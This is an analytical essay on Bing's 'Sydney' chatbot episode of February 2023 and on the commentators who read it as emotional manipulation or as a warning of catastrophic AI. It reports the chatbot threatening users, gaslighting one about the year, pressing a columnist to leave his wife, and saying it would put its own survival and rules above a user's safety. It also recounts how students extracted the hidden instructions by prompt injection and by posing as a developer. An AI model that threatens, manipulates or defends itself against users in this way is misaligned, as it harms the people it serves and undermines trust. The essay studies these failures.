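# Bing's "Sydney" as a Case of Emotional Manipulation: The Argument and the Evidence

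## What Bing's chatbot said to users in February 2023

Sydney was Microsoft's internal code name for the chat mode of its Bing search engine. In February 2023, early testers met a persona, or consistent conversational character, with that name. The chatbot ran on a model from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. It disputed what year it was, threatened a student and a philosophy professor, and pressed a newspaper columnist to leave his wife for it. Ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited conversations to five exchanges.

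Commentators drew two different lessons from the episode. Some thought it mainly showed that chatbots can manipulate people emotionally, using guilt, affection, fear or similar feelings to influence them in a way that bypasses or exploits their judgement. Lazar (2023), the professor whom the chatbot threatened, took this view within days. The worry extends to companion chatbots such as Replika and Character.AI, which people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. Others saw the episode as an early sign of AI systems that could escape control and endanger humanity. Connor Leahy, head of the AI safety company Conjecture, called Sydney "a warning shot" in TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That's No Laughing Matter*.

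### From the launch to the threats

Microsoft (2023) announced the new Bing on 7 February as a limited desktop preview with a waitlist, and planned to open it to millions of people within weeks.

The chatbot's instructions leaked almost at once. Chatbot makers commonly begin every conversation with hidden text that describes how the chatbot should behave. Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, extracted Bing's instructions by prompt injection (typing a message that gets a model to override or disclose its instructions), and by 9 February the programmer Simon Willison (2023) was quoting them on his blog. Marvin von Hagen, a 23-year-old student in Germany, got much the same text by posing as an OpenAI developer. The rules required "Sydney" to identify itself as Bing Search, keep its code name secret, and give replies that were "positive, interesting, entertaining and engaging". If a user asked to see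 or change the rules, it had to decline because they were "confidential and permanent". Microsoft confirmed that the rules were real, as BGR reported. Several people also obtained nearly identical text by different methods, which is evidence that the model didn't invent it, as language models sometimes do.

On 12 February a Reddit user asked where the new *Avatar* film was showing. The chatbot replied that *Avatar: The Way of Water* was not out yet because its release date was 16 December 2022. It gave the correct current date at first, but when the user pointed out that December 2022 was in the past, it said the year was 2022. It suggested that the user's phone might have a virus, called the user "unreasonable and stubborn", and finally demanded an apology, providing a button to click to make one. Willison (2023), in *Bing*, reproduced the exchange and considered whether it was a prank,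 but thought the screenshots were genuine because they matched other testers' accounts. Stronger evidence comes from Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, he got the same argument out of the chatbot by asking about a different film, *Black Panther: Wakanda Forever*, and one reply called him "confused or delusional".

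Von Hagen went back to the chatbot on 14 February, five days after posting its rules on Twitter. He asked what it knew about him, what it thought of him, and whether protecting its rules mattered more than not harming him. The screen showed two web searches, one for his name and one for "Bing Chat". The chatbot then gave his university and his number of Twitter followers, mentioned his tweet about the rules, and called him "a potential threat to my integrity and safety". It said its rules mattered more than not harming him, promised not to harm him "unless you harm me first", and warned that it would report him to the authorities if he tried again. TIME printed a somewhat different wording, and The Day's *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you* printed a third, so he evidently asked more than once.

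That same evening Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, talked to the chatbot for two hours. He published his account, *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (Roose, 2023), with the transcript on 16 February. He had asked about the code name and the rules, then about the chatbot's "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the part of the psyche that people hide. About an hour in, the chatbot told him it loved him, and it kept returning to the subject whenever he changed it.

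Lazar's exchange with the chatbot apparently took place on 16 February, the date on one of his posts that My Modern Met reproduced. His screen recording shows the chatbot writing "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you" and similar threats before the text disappears. In another post he said it had threatened to kill him for exposing its plans to Roose, so by then Sydney's publicity was appearing in its conversations. The chatbot also compared Matt O'Brien, an Associated Press reporter, to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin, according to WHYY's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some 'crazy and unhinged things'*. It told a journalist at The Verge that it had spied on Microsoft employees through their webcams, a claim for which there was no evidence. As Roose pointed out, the chatbot could not carry out any of the destructive acts it described.

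### How a language model comes to have a persona

That same week, OpenAI described the making of ChatGPT as a two-step process, which Mollman (2023) summarised for Fortune in *Unnerving interactions with ChatGPT and the new Bing*. In pre-training, a model learns to predict what comes next in a huge body of text, much of it from the internet. In fine-tuning, human reviewers follow written guidelines to steer it towards the kinds of answer the company wants.

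When someone uses the finished model, it still predicts what comes next. The program takes all the text of the conversation so far, including the hidden instructions, the user's messages, any web pages the software has fetched, and the chatbot's own earlier replies. It computes how probable each possible next word (or piece of a word) is, picks one, adds it to the end, and repeats. The choice is usually partly random, which is why von Hagen could ask similar questions and get different wordings.

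Sydney's personality is not stored in a file; it is whatever character makes the next reply a likely continuation, given the model's training and the text so far. Fine-tuning is supposed to fix that character as a helpful assistant, but it does so loosely. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), a study of how models behave in long exchanges, describes an argument that the assistant is an underspecified fictional character, whose gaps the model fills with patterns from its training text.

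Sean McGregor (2023), in *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv*, compared this to improvised comedy, where actors accept whatever premise their partner offers and build on it. If Microsoft's instructions had described Sydney as a one-armed German astronaut, the model would have played one. To show how weakly an instruction can constrain a model, McGregor asked ChatGPT never to reply with the phrase "two bits". It agreed, but when he typed "Shave and a haircut...", it completed the jingle. Such an instruction is more text in the model's input, and a strong enough cue elsewhere in the conversation can override it.

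*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) discusses anthropomorphism, the attribution of human feelings, intentions or personality to a machine. One of its examples is a reply to von Hagen in which the chatbot said it would probably choose its own survival over his. The paper argues that the dialogue system was playing a character with a need to survive, a kind common in fiction and on internet forums, and had no such need itself. The paper is mainly about models before fine-tuning, and concedes that it is unclear how well the role-play account applies to models after fine-tuning. It also cites experiments in which some kinds of fine-tuning made models express a wish for self-preservation more often.

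Given how the chatbot worked, leading questions are an obvious possible explanation for its replies. Roose invited it to speak as its shadow self and to be "as unfiltered as possible", and anyone who has read science fiction could predict that a chatbot's shadow self would long to be free. McGregor thought that every reply in the transcript could be explained by the hidden rules, the earlier messages or the statistics of human speech online. That is probably too easy, since the statistics of human speech online could be used to explain nearly any reply. The declaration of love is harder to attribute to leading questions because Roose did not ask for it, though he had just told the chatbot that he trusted and liked it, and had asked to hear a secret.

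The length of a conversation matters too, because the opening instructions become a smaller part of what the model is reading as the conversation grows. Researchers now call the result persona drift, and *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites work from 2024 that found significant drift within eight rounds of conversation. The subject of the conversation seems to matter at least as much. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measured how assistant-like a model's internal activity was while it talked to a second model playing the user, in 100 conversations per topic of up to 15 turns each. The model stayed in character when helping with coding and writing. It drifted a long way when the simulated user worked through emotional problems or asked philosophical questions about AI and self-awareness, even though nobody in these conversations was trying to break its rules. Roose's questions about the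 chatbot's stress, feelings and hidden self were of this kind. Newer models can also drift. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 of them from ten organisations in long programming sessions and found that some drifted almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. None of these studies tested Bing's model, so drift is a plausible but unconfirmed explanation for what the chatbot said to Roose.

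Drift cannot explain the reply to von Hagen. Bing's rules allowed the greeting "This is Bing" only at the start of a conversation, and the reply opens with those words, so the threat was apparently the first thing the chatbot wrote to him. The web searches look more important here. They brought his tweet about the leak into the text that the model was continuing, and his question had already set the rules against his safety. The reply also recites parts of the leaked document, including the ban on creative writing for influential politicians. The timeline in *Notes from Bing Chat* (Willison, 2024) includes another case, which Benj Edwards of Ars Technica reported on 14 February. The chatbot became hostile after a user fed it an Ars Technica article about the chatbot's weaknesses. When a model is given text about a secretive chatbot under attack and has to write that chatbot's next line, a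 defensive reply is an easy continuation.

### Microsoft's explanation and an outside guess

Microsoft gave its account on 15 February in *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post on the first week of testing. The company wrote that in sessions of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies outside the "designed tone". It gave two reasons: very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes reflected the tone of the user's messages. The company added that this took a lot of prompting and that most people would never see it.

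Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, was more candid with Roose the same day. Scott did not know why the chatbot had declared its love, but he thought the length and range of the conversation might have contributed, and said such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". Microsoft later wrote in a post that internal testing would not typically uncover chats this long and complex, although a user in India had complained about "Sidney" on a public forum in November 2022.

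Neither explanation covers how Microsoft had trained the model, so outsiders guessed. Willison had the simplest guess, that Microsoft may have skipped reinforcement learning from human feedback, which OpenAI had used to train ChatGPT. In that step, people pick the better of a model's replies, and further training makes replies like those more likely. Willison suggested that Microsoft had instead written the Sydney document and attached it to a newer OpenAI model. ChatGPT had been public since November without producing anything like Bing's transcripts, which is a fair reason to suspect the training. The existence of the Sydney document is a poor reason, because ChatGPT also had hidden rules, as BGR noted. Willison offered the idea as a theory, and it should be kept separate from what Microsoft said.

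### The first remedy

On Friday 17 February, Microsoft limited users to five turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. After the fifth turn, users had to start a new topic, which cleared the earlier text so that the model would not "get confused", as Microsoft put it in its notice. The company reported that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations ran to 50 messages or more. Many testers still wanted the longer chats back. Within a week Microsoft had raised the limits to six turns and 60 chats, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*.

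A five-turn limit would have ended Roose's conversation long before the chatbot declared its love, but it would not have helped von Hagen, whom the chatbot threatened in its first reply. Microsoft also revised the chatbot's instructions so that it would refuse to discuss life, existence or sentience and would end the conversation if it disagreed with the user. A question about its feelings was now enough to close the chat. The first remedy therefore restricted emotional talk directly, although Microsoft had not named emotion as the problem in either its first-week post or its notice of the limits.

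## Critics who saw emotional manipulation of users

Reporters had named emotion as the problem, though Microsoft had not. In mid-February The Verge's *Microsoft's Bing is an emotionally manipulative liar* described a chatbot that sulked, insulted people and gaslighted them (tried to make them doubt what they knew to be true), but also reported that plenty of people were enjoying it. Over the next month, ethicists and columnists developed the complaint into arguments about how chatbots would affect their users. They shared the view, here called the manipulation reading, that the main lesson of the episode was about chatbots emotionally manipulating users.

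The critics feared different things. Some objected to machines that fake feelings, some worried about people becoming attached to chatbots, and one worried mostly about chatbots that work for advertisers. Evidence for one of these harms doesn't necessarily support the others. Someone can grieve for a chatbot that never tried to sell them anything, and a chatbot could talk a customer into a bad purchase even if the customer felt no affection for it.

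### Faked feelings

Carissa Véliz (2023), a philosopher at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, made the fullest case against simulated emotion in *Chatbots shouldn't use emojis*, a column for Nature. She began with the kissing emoji that accompanied the chatbot's declaration of love to Roose. She argued that people respond instinctively to anything that looks like a face, even a crude drawing, so an emoji affects us whether or not its sender feels anything. She cited a 2006 experiment in which people using an honour system for tea and coffee paid more when they felt watched, even if only by a photograph of a pair of eyes. She added that people underestimate how easily they can be fooled, which a 2021 study had found for misinformation.

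She assumed that companies design chatbots as impersonators. A chatbot answers as if it had experiences, but it is not a moral agent and nobody can hold it responsible. When a person lies to you or plays on your feelings, you can guess at the motive and demand redress. A chatbot that sends a crying-with-laughter emoji is "doubly deceptive", because it isn't laughing and can't laugh.

Véliz predicted that such machines would use people's empathy to lead them into harmful mistakes, and so undermine their autonomy. Her examples were a hypothetical AI that shames someone into buying an expensive product and a real case in which Amazon's Alexa told a ten-year-old girl who wanted a challenge to touch a penny to a live electrical outlet. The Alexa case fits her argument badly, because the girl ignored the advice and Véliz mentions no show of feeling by Alexa. It is a case of dangerous advice, from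 which Véliz extrapolates to emotional manipulation by more persuasive machines. The accountability gap is also narrowed by the fact that people can hold a chatbot's maker responsible even if they can't hold the chatbot responsible. Véliz herself pointed to a British proposal to make social-media executives answer for failing to protect children.

She proposed keeping emojis and emotive language out of chatbots meant to inform people, and making chatbots noticeably unlike humans. She responded to the objection that companies profit from flattery and warmth by saying that Microsoft had already stopped Bing from answering questions about its feelings.

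Benj Edwards, the Ars Technica reporter, had reached a similar view a month earlier. In *AI-powered Bing Chat loses its mind when fed Ars Technica article*, Edwards (2023) wrote that it might be unethical to give people the impression that the chatbot had feelings and opinions, when it was producing "convincing strings of probabilities" that changed from one session to the next. He warned that people's tendency to trust language models emotionally could one day serve "mass public manipulation". Two days later he wrote on Twitter that it was "deeply manipulative" to give people the impression that Bing Chat had human emotions. He has since deleted the post, but Willison copied it to his blog.

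In that sentence, the manipulator is whoever gives the impression, which means Microsoft. The objection would stand even if the chatbot had never threatened or flattered anyone. The chatbot had also turned on Edwards, so he was not a detached observer. Harrison Dupré reported in *Bing AI Flies Into Unhinged Rage at Journalist* that it called Edwards "the culprit and the enemy".

In *AI search engines are not your friends*, an essay for The Verge, Robertson made a narrower complaint about design. Bing had told one user "You have lost my trust and respect", and it called a Verge reporter who wrote about its mistakes biased and unfair. Robertson found these replies hilarious and doubted that Microsoft had intended them, but pointed out that they deflected criticism of the product. Most people dislike being mean, so they soften their criticism of anything that seems to have feelings. Users who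 are gentle with a search engine will find fewer of its faults, and companies can exploit that. Of the arguments about design, this one most closely matches what the chatbot did. When Edwards asked two testers to show it his outlet's article about its hidden rules, it disputed the article both times. When pressed further, it called the evidence a hoax by someone who wanted to harm it.

### Attachment and loneliness

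Soon after Roose's article came out, L. M. Sacasas centred his argument on loneliness in *The Prompt Box is a Minefield*, published in The Convivial Society, his newsletter on technology and culture. He based his fears on two beliefs he called mundane: people want to know others and be known by them, and in an age of growing isolation far too many don't get this. To him, a chatbot that can hold a convincing conversation seemed made to exploit that want.

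Sacasas used this to reinterpret the story of ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist. Its inventor, Joseph Weizenbaum, was shocked at how quickly people got emotionally involved with it, and thought it had induced delusions in normal people. Sacasas suggested that these people were lonely and found it hard to resist the illusion that someone was listening to them with care.

His main evidence of attachment came from Replika. After a legal challenge in Italy, the company cut off erotic conversations, and users were distraught. One said "it's like losing a best friend", and the moderators of a Replika forum on Reddit posted suicide-prevention resources. The case is good evidence that people get attached to chatbots and suffer when they lose them. It is much weaker evidence of manipulation, because the company caused the distress by withdrawing a feature, which did not require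 bypassing users' judgement.

Sacasas was more disturbed that a chatbot, without any motive, might trigger or reinforce the darkest thoughts of someone already in a fragile state. He feared it could push people inclined to violence in the same way, and he speculated that weaponised chatbots would radicalise people better than YouTube. He admitted that he had no professional expertise in mental health, only the experience of loving people with severe depression and anxiety. Sydney is an odd illustration of his fear because it became notorious mostly for contradicting people. A chatbot would more likely reinforce dark thoughts through sycophancy, the tendency to agree with and flatter the user.

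In *What will happen to society when "AI lovers" fool millions of people?*, the physicist Marcelo Gleiser (2023) also expected lonely people to become infatuated with chatbots. He wrote that the danger was humans falling in love with an algorithm so humanlike that they believed it was real and could return their feelings. He considered the idea of an AI falling in love with a human meaningless.

The danger Gleiser described therefore involves a false belief about the machine. Sacasas wrote of an illusion that is hard to resist, which can affect even someone who knows it is an illusion. Reminding users that they are talking to a bot, as Véliz proposed, should help a good deal if false beliefs cause the harm. It may not help if the cause is loneliness, because a lonely person can agree with the reminder and carry on.

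Eisikovits (2023), who directs the Applied Ethics Center at UMass Boston, argued in *The ChatGPT choice* that the risk extends beyond lonely people because nearly everyone projects human qualities onto things. People name boats and storms, and some talk to their pets as if the animals had human emotions. In Japan, elderly people grow attached to care robots and sometimes treat them as their own children, although the robots neither look nor talk like people. Chatbots do sound like people, and engineers were already connecting them to humanoid robots such as Ameca. He predicted "psychological entanglement", meaning that people would fall in love with machines, feel a deep kinship with them or be open to political manipulation by them. He did not trust companies to prevent this, given how social-media firms had treated their users' mental health.

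Eisikovits also described ChatGPT and similar systems as sentence completion applications, "nothing more, nothing less". That description of what language models can do is now badly out of date. His argument about attachment still holds, because it depends on what people project onto a machine, and they can project more onto a more capable one.

### Chatbots that sell

Ezra Klein was less shaken by Roose's transcript than most. In *The Imminent Danger of A.I. Is One We're Not Talking About*, a New York Times column that Portside also ran as *Is Fear of AI Really Fear of Capitalism?*, Klein (2023) argued that Roose had asked for something weird, and a predictive text system trained on countless stories about rogue AI had supplied it. He asked whom the chatbot had been serving, since Roose wanted a good story and got one, while Microsoft was embarrassed. Klein wrote that this could be called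 a chatbot going rogue or one "understanding Roose perfectly".

Klein expected the companies to fix this, and the fix worried him. Language models are expensive, investors want returns, and search makes its money from advertising. A later Bing might therefore hold a lot of personal data about its users and coolly manipulate them for whichever advertiser paid most. Scammers, political campaigns and foreign governments could use the same technology. Klein said he would feel better about an assistant that charged a monthly fee, but he doubted the market would favour one, because free, ad-supported services might collect more data and train better systems.

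Klein assumed that a well-informed machine could persuade people of much more than today's advertisements can. This is the weakest part of his argument, and he acknowledged the difficulty. He cited Tim Hwang's book *Subprime Attention Crisis*, which argues that digital advertising mostly doesn't work, and then asked what would happen if it worked much better. The question is reasonable, but the history of ineffective advertising gives some reason to doubt that it will. Sacasas had also doubted data-driven persuasion, especially in politics. He changed his mind about chatbots because one trained on your profile could hold a conversation with you, which a targeted advertisement can't do.

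Klein also overstated the premise about the product. He wrote that language models "are built to persuade", having been trained to convince humans that they are nearly human. Learning to predict text and please reviewers may make them persuasive, but persuasion is not the stated aim. Klein made a stronger point in response to AI researchers who complained that journalists anthropomorphised chatbots. He replied that the researchers themselves had made the systems sound human when they could have kept them "recognizably alien".

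Sydney is weak evidence for Klein's forecast, since it wasn't serving an advertiser and its declarations of love to Roose didn't sell anything. Klein used it to illustrate a technology whose business model did not yet exist. The Bing he imagined wouldn't need to seem lovable either. It might manipulate customers through guilt or affection, but it might simply predict what they want and when they are likely to give in, which would be a less emotional form of manipulation.

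### A search engine with a personality

In *Worse than wrong, Microsoft's 'Sydney' is too convincing*, a Bloomberg column from mid-February, Parmy Olson argued that emotional manipulation was a more serious risk than wrong answers. She noted that millions of people had already had emotional conversations with artificial romantic partners on Replika, but they had chosen a relationship app. People expected Bing to help them find information, and anyone, including vulnerable users, might end up in a long conversation with it. Olson suggested that Microsoft consider a simple summarising tool instead, and guessed that if the company had made its chatbot friendlier than ChatGPT, it had raised the odds of bad behaviour.

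To explain who would suffer, Olson cited Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face, who had co-led Google's AI ethics team. Mitchell said people could now see how such a system might persuasively urge someone to attempt suicide or leave their husband, and could imagine the effect on those "who are less stable, who are easily persuaded, or who are kids".

Caroline Sinders, a design researcher whom Jezebel interviewed, similarly wondered how a chatbot that would try to talk a journalist out of his marriage would respond to a teenager who brought up self-harm. In the same article, Olivia Snow, a researcher at UCLA, objected to the persona itself, which she thought revived a stereotype of women as unhinged and stalker-like in pursuit of men. Microsoft replied to Jezebel that more than 70% of testers had given the chatbot's answers a thumbs up, but that doesn't rule out serious harm to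 a few users.

Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, used much of the same vocabulary and the same examples as the critics who saw manipulation, but his concern was misinformation. Writing in The Conversation on 17 February, he recounted Sydney's threats, its attempt to break up Roose's marriage and its effort to "gaslight" a user about the year. He warned that chatbots produce what is probable rather than what is true, so "truth" will become harder to pin down if people come to rely on them for search, whereas an ordinary search at least lets people compare sources.

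### Who was at risk, and compared with what

Sacasas, Gleiser and Olson were mainly concerned about vulnerable users, whose age, loneliness, illness or distress makes harmful influence more likely or more damaging. The others were concerned about users in general. Véliz warned readers who felt sure they could never be manipulated, Eisikovits and Klein wrote about ordinary people and customers, and Edwards spoke of the mass public.

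These positions require different evidence. If nearly everyone is susceptible, an experiment on ordinary adults should find an effect. If the harm falls on a few fragile people, the same experiment could find almost no average effect even if some users were seriously harmed, and researchers would have to look for those users directly.

Few of these writers compared manipulation with the danger of human extinction. Klein came closest. He described the paper clip maximizer, a thought experiment in which a powerful AI told to make paper clips destroys the world, and then raised the "more banal, and perhaps more pressing" problem of whom the machines will serve. He did not say that the thought experiment was mistaken. Eisikovits rejected such fears as groundless, at least for language models, and called the question of machine sentience a red herring. Sacasas mentioned existential risk only to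 say that it was not his interest.

The rest compared manipulation with false information. Véliz thought manipulation was getting too little attention relative to misinformation, and Olson considered it a bigger concern than wrong answers. In February and March 2023, then, most of these critics were replying to people who thought the trouble with chatbots was that they got facts wrong, not to people who feared the end of humanity.

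### A few strange chats and an old program

An obvious objection is that these writers generalised from a handful of bizarre conversations. Véliz, Sacasas, Eisikovits and Klein all discuss the exchange that Roose, a journalist, had steered in a strange direction. Long conversations were also rare. Microsoft told Ars Technica that 90% of sessions had fewer than 15 messages (*Microsoft "lobotomized" AI-powered Bing Chat, and its fans aren't happy*, 2023). The chatbot unsettled Roose but did not persuade him of anything it pressed on him, and he stayed with his wife, so the most famous example of manipulation is a failed attempt. Critics who faulted others for reading the end of the world into one transcript could be accused of something similar.

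The reply is that much of the critics' case rested on how people respond to machines that talk, as well as on Sydney itself. The evidence for that goes back to ELIZA, a program Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s. According to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), he meant it as a platform for research into conversation between people and machines, and did not intend to invent the chatbot.

ELIZA looked for keywords and applied a rule to the sentence that contained them. It could turn "I am" and any words that followed into "How long have you been" and the same words, whatever they meant. If no rule applied, it replied with a stock phrase such as "please go on". Weizenbaum modeled it on a Rogerian psychotherapist, who lets the client lead, because a program could keep up that kind of conversation without knowing anything about the world. Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind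 the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life* quotes his 1966 report that some people "have been very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human.

The best-known case is Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary, who asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to ELIZA in private. IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* points out that she had watched him build the program over many months, so she can't have asked because she didn't know what it was. The New Republic's *Does It Hold Up?* quotes a much better-informed user, OpenAI's head of safety, who talked to ChatGPT's new voice mode about stress and work-life balance in 2023 and felt "heard & warm". Both cases suggest that knowing they are talking to a machine doesn't always stop people from responding to it emotionally.

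The ELIZA effect is the tendency to credit a conversing machine with far more complicated abilities than it has. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) argues that ChatGPT seems designed to encourage this tendency, because the plain meaning of its replies misleads users about how it works and what it can do. The paper thus holds the design partly responsible, as Véliz and Edwards had.

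The ELIZA evidence only partly meets the objection. It supports the premise that people respond emotionally to a program even when they know what it is, but it doesn't support the forecasts, because the secretary's story ends with her wanting privacy. Weizenbaum didn't report that ELIZA had changed anyone's decisions, and a program that mostly turned statements into questions could hardly push anyone toward a particular one. The evidence is also anecdotal, and much of it comes from Weizenbaum himself. It supports Klein's fear least, since that fear depends on what advertisers can do with personal data.

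The digital media scholar Noah Wardrip-Fruin raised another difficulty in *EP 2.3* (2008). He recalled that after his first conversation with ELIZA as a teenager, he started to play with it, and he argued that well-known accounts of the program concentrate on the first impression and leave out how prolonged use turns into a game. Many of Bing's testers were also playing. A reader of The Convivial Society, commenting on Sacasas's essay, similarly argued that Sydney's spell depended on novelty and exclusive access, and predicted that once everyone had such a chatbot, people would laugh at its mistakes as they did at Siri's.

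People who played with ELIZA soon found its limits because the program was so simple. Sydney's limits were harder to find, and some users became attached to it within days. When Microsoft restricted the chatbot, Ars Technica collected reactions from Reddit. One user compared the change to cutting off a toddler's legs, and a popular post argued that nobody could be sure the chatbot's pain was fake. Readers also wrote to Ars Technica believing they had found secret Microsoft documents or a way to help the chatbot break free, but the chatbot had made these up. The comments are self-selected and some are probably half joking, but unlike Roose's transcript, they come from ordinary testers.

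The Ars Technica article concluded that a language model "can form powerful emotional bonds with people". In an amended version quoted by a university blog, Ars Technica wrote instead that people can form powerful emotional attachments to a language model. The correction fits the evidence better, because the Reddit posts show what users felt but are not evidence of any bond on the chatbot's side.

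### "Our first encounter with manipulative AI"

Critics continued to see Sydney as manipulative after Microsoft renamed the chatbot Copilot. On 19 November 2024, Edwards and Willison looked back at it in a live online conversation for Ars Technica called *Bing Chat: Our First Encounter with Manipulative AI*. Ars Technica's announcement, *Ars Live*, suggested that the most dangerous thing about language models in the short term may be their ability to manipulate people emotionally, and that Sydney was arguably the world's first large-scale encounter with a "truly manipulative" system. In his notes on the event, Willison recalled that the chatbot had started gaslighting and defaming people as soon as it launched.

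The event is modest evidence of how far the reading had spread, because both speakers had covered the story in February 2023 and Edwards had called the product manipulative then. It is better evidence that the reading still made sense to close observers 21 months later. The word "first" is debatable, because millions of people had already confided in Replika. In 2023 Edwards had thought it manipulative to give people the impression that Bing had feelings, which was a charge against Microsoft, but by 2024 the accusation was against the AI system itself. According to the same announcement, the launch had alarmed AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, and had helped to prompt prominent letters warning of the dangers of AI.

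## Commentators who saw a warning of catastrophe

Few of the people alarmed by the launch thought Bing itself was dangerous. Connor Leahy told TIME that it was no reason to head for the nearest bunker. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote in *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk?* that Bing did not even remotely seem to pose a risk of global catastrophe. They worried that a much more capable system might misbehave as Sydney had, and saw the episode as an early sign of this. This report calls their view the catastrophe reading.

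### A smiling mask and a larger model

Leahy called language models "alien", meaning that nobody should expect a huge pile of mathematics, trained on the whole internet, to reason in ways that people find normal. In his view, training with human feedback only puts a smiley-face mask on the system, and an unexpected prompt can knock it off. He expected later systems to get better at manipulating humans and making plans, and called Bing "the type of system that I expect will become existentially dangerous". Von Hagen, whom the chatbot had threatened, felt safe at the time but feared the day when an AI could really harm him, because he thought humanity would by then have a problem too.

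The mask implies that training can hide bad behaviour without removing it, and that something inhuman lies underneath. There is now decent evidence for the first idea. Zershaaneh Qureshi's summary of a podcast with the AI safety researcher Owain Evans describes experiments on models that had learned to misbehave from bad training data. Evans tried several common remedies, such as mixing in good data or adding corrective training. The models then looked almost entirely well behaved in ordinary tests, but the misbehaviour often came back when a prompt resembled the context in which they had learned it. Evans disagrees with Leahy about what lies underneath. Evans currently guesses that most sophisticated goal-directed behaviour in models works through personas and not through a hidden alien agent.

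Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, made a more technical argument in *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where many members worry about AI risk. An AI system is misaligned when it behaves in ways its makers or users do not intend, and Hubinger collected examples of behaviour that Microsoft and OpenAI presumably had not wanted. He was fairly sure the screenshots were real because they shared quirks, such as repetition, that a human forger would find hard to imitate.

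He was surprised by how bad the fine-tuning seemed, since many of the failures looked new or worse compared with ChatGPT's. He didn't know the reason, but he offered what he called a "scary hypothesis": Bing might run on a larger model, and failures in which a model acts like an agent with its own interests might be harder to remove from larger models. A paper he had worked on had found some evidence of this. If he was right, the problem would get worse as companies built larger models.

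The guess about size was apparently correct, since the model was an early version of GPT-4. But the GPT-4 that OpenAI released in March 2023 did not become known for threatening people, so size alone can't explain Sydney. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, proposed a more ordinary explanation, which Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *AI #1*, his roundup of the week's events. Gwern suspected that Microsoft had taken a more or less raw GPT-4, hurriedly tuned it on sample dialogues and connected it to web search so that it could launch before Google. This resembles Willison's guess about skipped training. If it is right, Sydney is better evidence of Microsoft's haste than of the limits of careful training.

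### Russell's "marry me" goal

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, testified on 25 July 2023 at a US Senate hearing called *Oversight of A.I.* (2023). In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023), he used Roose's conversation with Sydney to explain how a language model might acquire goals that nobody gave it.

Russell began with the fact that a language model learns by imitating human writing. People usually choose their words to serve some larger aim, such as selling a product, winning an election or persuading someone to marry them. A model trained on text in many languages learns a separate mode for each language, and Russell thought it reasonable to expect that it would also learn a mode for each of these aims. Once something in a conversation activates a mode, the model tends to choose words that achieve that goal. With Roose, something seemed to activate the "marry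 me" goal. Roose tried to talk about garden rakes and programming languages, but the chatbot kept returning to its love for him.

Because millions of people wrote the training text for different purposes, a model may not have consistent goals. It might try to persuade one user that global warming is a serious threat and another that it is a hoax.

The persistence that Russell pointed to is real, but it is weak evidence of a goal. By the end of the conversation, the model was continuing a text that contained pages of declarations of love, and a program that continues patterns would probably have produced more of them without aiming at anything. Russell wrote only that models *may* be forming their own objectives, and said that nobody could find out what they were. He also thought that the language models of 2023 were poor at complex plans because they had no long deliberation or lasting memory.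 He saw such limits as signs that they were not yet general-purpose AI, but warned against complacency because many research groups were trying to overcome them. Newer models have much less trouble with long plans.

### From Sydney to stronger systems

The commentators put it in different ways, but their shared inference runs roughly as follows:

1. A leading company released a system that behaved in ways the company had not intended.
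2. The company could not fully explain the behaviour and had not caught it before the launch.
3. Companies will build stronger systems by similar methods and under similar pressure to release them early, so those systems may also behave in unintended ways.
4. Stronger systems will have more power to act, so a similar failure could do much more damage, perhaps more than anyone could repair.

Microsoft more or less conceded that it had not intended the behaviour. Jordi Ribas, its vice-president for search and AI, wrote that long sessions could lead to answers "in a tone that we did not intend", as Fortune (2023) reported. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thought it disingenuous to reduce the failures to a matter of tone, but his criticism means that Microsoft admitted too little, and the admission still stands. Microsoft's technology chief could not tell Roose why the chatbot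 had declared its love. Karnofsky thought the lack of a clear explanation was both central and disturbing. "You just don't know what you just made", he wrote, describing how companies spend huge sums on training a model, find out afterwards whether it is polite or hostile, and then have to speculate about why.

The prediction about later systems is harder to support from a single case. If Microsoft left out a training step that OpenAI already knew how to do, a more careful company could avoid the failure. The prediction then depends as much on whether competing companies will be careful as on the technology. The claim about power to act was plausible even in 2023. Russell pointed out that AI systems could already send email, post on social media, buy things online and hire people to carry out tasks.

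These warnings don't depend on Sydney having been conscious or having wanted anything. Russell thought the problem was competence, as it is for a chess player who loses to a better one, and he blamed films for the idea that the main danger is machines becoming conscious. Mowshowitz was as alarmed as anyone, but he thought people who ask a text predictor how it feels shouldn't take the answer too seriously. Karnofsky's best guess was that Bing was "acting out a kind of story it's seen before", and he added that this could be dangerous too. If a chatbot with access to email sends a blackmail message because blackmail is the likely next event in the story, the recipient is no better off than if the chatbot had meant it.

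The four steps support a conclusion about serious harm, but human extinction is a much larger claim. Most arguments for it include the further premise that the system will persistently pursue some goal and get around the people who try to stop it. Writers who took the danger of extinction seriously disagreed about whether Sydney was evidence of it.

### Doubts among people who feared catastrophe

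*What Bing's chatbot can tell us about AI risk* was the most useful test of the inference. The article, from 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice to people who want to work on the world's biggest problems, said there was a small but real chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century, but that Bing told us little about it.

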